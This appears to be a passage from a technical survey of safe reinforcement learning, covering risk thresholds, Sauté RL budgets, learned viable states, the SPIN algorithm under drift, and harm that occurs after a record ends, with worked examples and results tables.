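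Chow and Pavone address this by making the current risk threshold part of the state. At each step the controller chooses an action and a threshold for every state that might follow, so that meeting those thresholds guarantees the current one. In Haviv's example, the 12.5% at the start becomes 20% in the unlucky region and 5% at y. Reaching either place then gives the controller no reason to change its plan, provided it keeps the threshold set for that place at the start and doesn't reset it to 12.5%.

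Haviv preferred to require every run to meet the limit. A policy that satisfies this requirement at the start also satisfies it from every state it can reach, so the lottery winner may no longer squander the money. But in Haviv's own example, no policy is feasible under this requirement, because half of all runs enter the region with 20%. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to consequences that a decision can affect, which would permit b at y. Their approach makes sense if the limit protects whoever is near the system at the time. If the limit caps a fleet's total pollution, the original limit is the right one, because good decisions should compensate for bad luck elsewhere.

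#### A different starting point

Whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost depends on where runs usually start, so the same policy in the same environment can break the limit if the starting states change. In Szepesvári's two-state example, a quarter of the runs start on the right, and their surplus lets the other runs move right a third of the time. If only 10% of runs started on the right, the second total would average 0.1 − 0.9/3 = −0.2, below its minimum of 0.

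*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how much worse than optimal a policy becomes when the starting distribution changes. It defines a form of regret that also applies to policies that break their constraints, but its analysis concentrates on starting distributions for which the policy still satisfies them, so the results mostly concern lost reward. A policy that must satisfy its constraints wherever runs begin has to satisfy them from each starting state separately, which leaves fewer policies to choose from.

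### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Sauté RL (Sootla and colleagues) adds the remaining safety budget to the state and applies the limit to every run, which avoids Haviv's problem. The budget at a later state depends only on what this run has already spent, not on what might have happened in another run, so a controller that replans with that budget is solving the rest of the same problem.

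After each step, the method updates the budget z by

new z = (z − cost) / γ

The division by γ accounts for discounting. With γ = 0.99, an unspent budget of 5 would grow to about 760 by step 500, because costs that late are heavily discounted. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for safety costs in their experiments, so the budget could not grow.

The method was compared with others on a simulated robot arm with a cost limit of 10 and a point robot from Safety Gym with a limit of 20. These figures come from the training runs, and higher rewards are better. The "worst 1%" columns give the cost that one run in 100 exceeded.

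| Method | Arm: reward | Arm: average cost | Arm: worst 1% | Point: reward | Point: average cost | Point: worst 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sauté TRPO | −61.4 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CPO | −60.9 | 10.0 | 13.2 | 2.93 | 17.9 | 58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −61.2 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 2.96 | 19.2 | 55 |
| Lagrangian with CVaR | −60.9 | 7.8 | 17.4 | 2.90 | 0.9 | 33 |

The other methods kept the average within the limit but not the worst runs. On a double-pendulum task, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learned to pursue reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so runs differed widely in ways the average did not show. Sauté TRPO kept at least 99% of runs within the limit on both tasks in the table and lost a little reward. In separate tests on Safety Gym, a few of its runs still broke the limit, so it did not achieve the theory's probability-one guarantee.

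The size of the penalty for running out of budget contributed to such failures. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad runs, but values of 10,000 and above caused new ones, probably because they disrupted training. When the researchers removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty, the policy left much of the budget unused and earned less reward.

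The method lets a user change the limit after training. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 worked at limits of 40 and 80 without retraining.

The method adds one number to the state for each constraint, which can increase the amount of training data needed. The experiments covered only one constraint at a time, and the method does not prevent violations during training. The robot also has to measure its costs while it works, because a collision that its sensors miss is not subtracted from the budget.

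### Learning which states can still be kept safe

A car can have its whole budget left and already be certain to crash. Suppose it moves 3 metres per step and braking reduces its speed by 1 metre per step each time. If it brakes immediately, it travels 2 metres in the next step and 1 in the one after, so it needs 3 metres to stop. At 2.5 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

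A state is *viable* if some sequence of actions can keep the system safe from there indefinitely. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the viable states from previously collected data. The calculation starts with all states that are safe now, and each round removes every state from which no action leads to a state still in the set. For a car driving at full speed towards a wall, the first round removes the state 1.5 metres from the wall, the second removes the one at 2.5 metres, and the one at 3.5 metres is never removed.

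For large problems, a neural network learns from recorded transitions in each round. A transition is a positive example if it caused no violation and ended in a state that survived the previous round. These labels are 0 or 1 regardless of how many steps ahead the calculation extends. In a discounted method with γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps ahead changes a state's value by only 0.007, which an ordinary approximation error could hide.

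If the algorithm removes a safe state by mistake, it cannot restore it, and the error can cause it to remove other states that lead there. The algorithm therefore keeps any state that began a long enough safe stretch in the data. Once the system is deployed, a policy that imitates good past trajectories proposes an action, and two other networks estimate whether the action leads to a viable state. If the lower of the two estimates is below a threshold, the system looks for an action with a lower cost.

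The method kept average cost within the limit in all 17 benchmark tasks, which covered robot control and driving, and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. This is good evidence that it works in practice, although an average cost within the limit is a weaker result than the method's goal of zero violations.

A theorem gives conditions under which the learned set contains only viable states. Transitions must be deterministic, and the old policy must have chosen safe continuations often enough for the network to recognise them. For example, if the old policy chose safe continuations at least 20% of the time and the network's probabilities are never wrong by more than 5 percentage points, any threshold above 5% and up to 15% works. If the old policy did so only 8% of the time, no threshold is certain to work. The error bound must hold in every round for all states still in the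 set, which nobody can check from a finite data set.

Viability cannot solve the problem of accumulating risk, because it requires safety with probability one. Both of the delivery robot's routes carry some risk of a collision, so the depot is not viable unless the robot is allowed to stay there.

### When the environment drifts

The longer a policy stays in use, the more likely its environment is to change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, show that small changes can have large effects over a long horizon. If the transition probabilities in each state shift by a total of ε between episodes, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected total reward can change by up to

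γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9, while the total can never exceed 100. An example in the paper reaches the bound exactly, so a better proof could not lower it.

Chandak and colleagues therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Suppose a candidate policy would have earned 10, 9, 8 and 7 in the last four months, while the existing policy earned 8 each month. The candidate's average is 8.5, so a method that ignores the trend would adopt it, even though the candidate would probably earn 6 next month.

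The Seldonian algorithm SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends the curve to forecast future performance. To measure the forecast's uncertainty, it repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve, a technique called the *wild bootstrap*. As in the insulin experiment, the candidate's lower bound must exceed the existing policy's upper bound.

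SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each algorithm adopted a policy worse than the existing one. The target was at most 5%.

| Algorithm | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
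| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignores drift did worst when the drift was slow. Fast drift made its estimates so noisy that it usually kept the existing policy, but under slow drift the noise was low enough for bad changes to pass. An engineer can't assume, then, that a slowly changing environment can be treated as constant. SPIN also improved the recommendations more than this test did whenever there was drift, but less when there was none. In a diabetes simulation with changing insulin sensitivity, the two algorithms brought similar gains, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%.

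SPIN's statistical guarantee holds only in the limit of many episodes, and the algorithm reuses test data, which may help explain why some rates exceeded 5%. SPIN also assumes that the change is gradual, which is false when a sensor is damaged, and that the system's own actions do not cause it, which is false when a recommender bores its users. Because SPIN relies on importance sampling, its estimates become very noisy when episodes contain many decisions.

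The other remedies help less with drift. Liu and colleagues' method for estimating state frequencies assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same. A learned set of viable states can become dangerously wrong. For example, if worn brakes reduce the car's speed by only 0.5 metres per step at each step, it needs 7.5 metres to stop, and the state at 3.5 metres is no longer viable. A budget in the state registers extra collisions as they happen, so the robot can become more careful, but its policy still reflects the old risks of each route.

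### Harm that appears after the record ends

A safety test can only count harm that occurs before a trajectory's record ends. In the insulin experiment of Thomas and colleagues, each history was one day. If a late dose lowered a patient's blood sugar after the record ended, the algorithm would attribute the harm to the next day's settings. The initial policy drew each day's settings independently, so this harm would be spread evenly over all the possible settings, and a dangerous one would look closer to average than it was, even with more data.

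Longer histories are the obvious remedy, but the number that match an alternative policy falls quickly as they get longer. Each alternative policy matched about a quarter of the 180 one-day histories. Grouping the same 180 days into three-day histories would leave only 60, and all three days would have to match, which has probability 1/64, so each alternative would have about one matching history on average. With 30-day histories, the probability of a match would be about one in 10¹⁸.

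Sauté RL doesn't solve this problem either, because a cost that arrives after the run ends cannot reduce its budget. Forecasting has the same limitation, since SPIN extends a trend in harm already measured. A set of viable states can help if the danger is visible in the state when the run ends. For example, a doctor could require a patient's blood sugar to end each day at a level that kept past patients safe overnight. This approach requires at least some records that continue long enough to show what happened next.

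ELF, the Seldonian method for delayed effects of lending decisions, depends on data about what later happened to earlier applicants. In diabetes treatment, persistently high blood sugar can take years to damage a patient's health, and few doctors could wait that long before changing a dose. They would have to limit something they can measure now, such as time spent above 180 mg/dL, and the guarantee would cover only that measurement.
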